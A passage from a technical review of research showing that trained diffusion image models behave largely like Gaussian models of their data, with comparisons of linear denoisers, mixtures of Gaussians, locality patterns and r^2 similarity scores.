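Li, Dai and Qu (2024), in *Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure*, tested denoisers on noisy photographs instead of pure noise. They found that the denoisers were strongly nonlinear for $\sigma$ between 0.1 and 20, where most of the recognizable content forms. Outside that range, the Gaussian denoiser's typical error was below 0.05 per pixel value. These results are compatible with Wang and Vastola's 99%, since an error of 0.1 per pixel value at $\sigma=10$ leaves 99.99% of the correction explained.

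Li and colleagues also fitted the best linear function to each trained denoiser and found that it was nearly identical to the Wiener filter. The ideal denoiser returns the average clean image given the noisy one, and its best linear fit is the Wiener filter for every data distribution. The match therefore suggests that the network denoises well, but it is not on its own evidence that images are Gaussian. The difference between the denoiser and its linear fit indicates how far the images are from Gaussian.

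That remainder shrank as the networks began to generalize. A network of fixed size reproduced its training images when trained on 68 portraits, but with tens of thousands it generated new faces and its denoiser moved closer to the Gaussian one. Reducing the network's size had a similar effect. A large network trained on 1,094 portraits produced faces resembling the Gaussian model's after about 840 passes through the data, then memorized the portraits as training continued.

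Li and colleagues use these results to explain why two networks trained on separate sets of 35,000 portraits turn the same noise into nearly the same face. The two sets have almost the same covariance, and the Gaussian model produces a similar face from that noise. Its samples barely changed when the researchers estimated the covariance from 1,094 portraits instead of 35,000.

Two theoretical papers suggest why diffusion models learn the Gaussian part first. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* proves, for a simple denoiser and artificial data, that learning pairwise statistics takes a number of samples proportional to the dimension, while learning the fourth cumulant takes at least the cube of the dimension. When the two kinds of statistics involve related hidden directions, a number proportional to the dimension is enough for both. *Generalization, memorization, and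 overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) studies kernel-like models with about as many samples as dimensions, and finds that the learned denoiser is linear apart from small corrections near the training images. The sampling path usually misses those corrections, so the model generates a Gaussian, whereas networks trained on photographs learn more than that.

### What the samples look like

Wang and Vastola found that when a Gaussian sample and the trained network's image start from the same noise, they have similar overall colours, backgrounds, placement of large shapes and shading of faces, but different edges and textures. Li and colleagues judged the Gaussian samples worse than the network's images, especially for CIFAR-10.

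*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) describes the Gaussian samples as over-saturated. One likely cause is that a Gaussian is unbounded. With a standard deviation of about 0.5 on a scale from $-1$ (black) to 1 (white), about 5% of pixel values fall outside the scale.

The paper already cited and *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) both measured the similarity with $r^2$, the share of the variation in a trained network's images that another model predicts from the same noise. In the table, "second network" means another trained diffusion model, and "exact denoiser" the one that reproduces training images.

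| Paper | Dataset | Gaussian | Second network | Exact denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niedoba and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.93 | −0.14 |
| | Portraits (FFHQ) | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| | Animal faces (AFHQ) | 0.68 | 0.85 | −0.23 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.41 | 0.85 | −0.55 |
| | Portraits (CelebA-HQ) | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| | MNIST | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.19 |

The two CIFAR-10 values for the Gaussian are far apart, so the result depends heavily on the set-up. Lukoianov and colleagues used a simpler network, only 10 sampling steps, and 128 starting points, whereas the other paper used 1,000. In both papers, the Gaussian did much better than the exact denoiser and clearly worse than a second network.

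More elaborate formulas have improved only modestly on the single Gaussian. Niedoba and colleagues average patches of training images and tune the patches to imitate a trained network. Their best $r^2$ values were 0.76 for CIFAR-10, 0.75 for the portraits and 0.67 for the animal faces.

$r^2$ gives most weight to broad areas of colour, which have the most variance, while the eye relies on edges, so a value of 0.72 doesn't mean that the Gaussian gets 72% of a picture right. Errors in fine detail explain only part of the 0.28 shortfall. The 2,855 weakest directions of CIFAR-10 hold only 5% of the variance, so even if the detail were completely unrelated to that of the real image, $r^2$ would fall by only about 0.10. The Gaussian must therefore also get some of the coarse layout wrong.

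### What more Gaussians add

In Wang and Vastola's experiments at noise levels above $\sigma\approx1.08$, a mixture with one Gaussian per CIFAR-10 class raised the explained share of the correction by less than 0.0025. To study lower noise levels, they divided the images into clusters of similar images and fitted a Gaussian to each. Extra clusters helped more as the noise fell. But at low noise, using more than about 100 clusters for CIFAR-10, or 200 to 500 for MNIST, worsened the match with the network because the mixture came too close to a list of training images.

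With more clusters, each one also needs fewer directions. At $\sigma=0.1$, 200 Gaussians with 384 directions each matched the network as well as 10 Gaussians with 1,024 directions each. Wang and Vastola compare this to a curved surface assembled from flat pieces. A single Gaussian covers the whole surface with one flat piece, which includes many pixel combinations that never occur in photographs.

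### Which features are second-order

Besides colour and shading, the covariance largely determines which input pixels a denoiser uses to estimate a given output pixel. Lukoianov and colleagues found that for CIFAR-10, a convolutional network and a transformer both relied on a small neighbourhood that shrank as the noise fell. The Wiener filter, which is computed from the covariance, has almost the same pattern. For centred portraits, the pattern followed facial features and changed with the position of the output pixel.

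They then added a faint letter W, in a random colour, to every CIFAR-10 image. This changed the covariance of the images but not their average. A network trained on these images developed a W-shaped pattern in its map, so the covariance caused the pattern and was not just correlated with it.

Second-order statistics miss most of the structure of edges, which depends on Fourier phases. They also don't distinguish a picture from its negative. A Gaussian is symmetric about its mean, so it is equally likely to produce any sample and the same sample with all its deviations from the average image reversed. Trained diffusion models retain some of this symmetry. In *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* (2025), Wang and Vastola cite later work in which reversing the sign of the starting noise produced portraits with opposite attributes, such as a different gender and skin colour.

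The covariance also misses how texture varies within a picture. In *The local low-dimensionality of natural images*, Hénaff, Ballé and colleagues (2014) describe the outputs of small image filters as Gaussian at each location, with a covariance that changes slowly across the picture. They reconstructed photographs almost perfectly from these local covariances. A single Gaussian fitted to many photographs averages the local covariances together. If half the patches are smooth sky with variance 0.1 and half are grass with variance 1.9, the Gaussian gives every patch a variance of 1, so its samples contain neither smooth sky nor realistic grass.

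Some structure does not affect the covariance at all, as in the three-bit example. *Denoising Is Stein* (2026) analyzes data in which a few hidden directions are non-Gaussian but have the same variance as the rest, so the fitted Gaussian is the same whichever directions are non-Gaussian.

Whether the mean and covariance capture an object's shape depends on how the photographs are framed. Those of centred portraits contain a recognizable face, but in CIFAR-10 a cat may be anywhere in the image and face either way. Averaging over these positions and orientations removes most of the cat's outline and leaves patches of colour.
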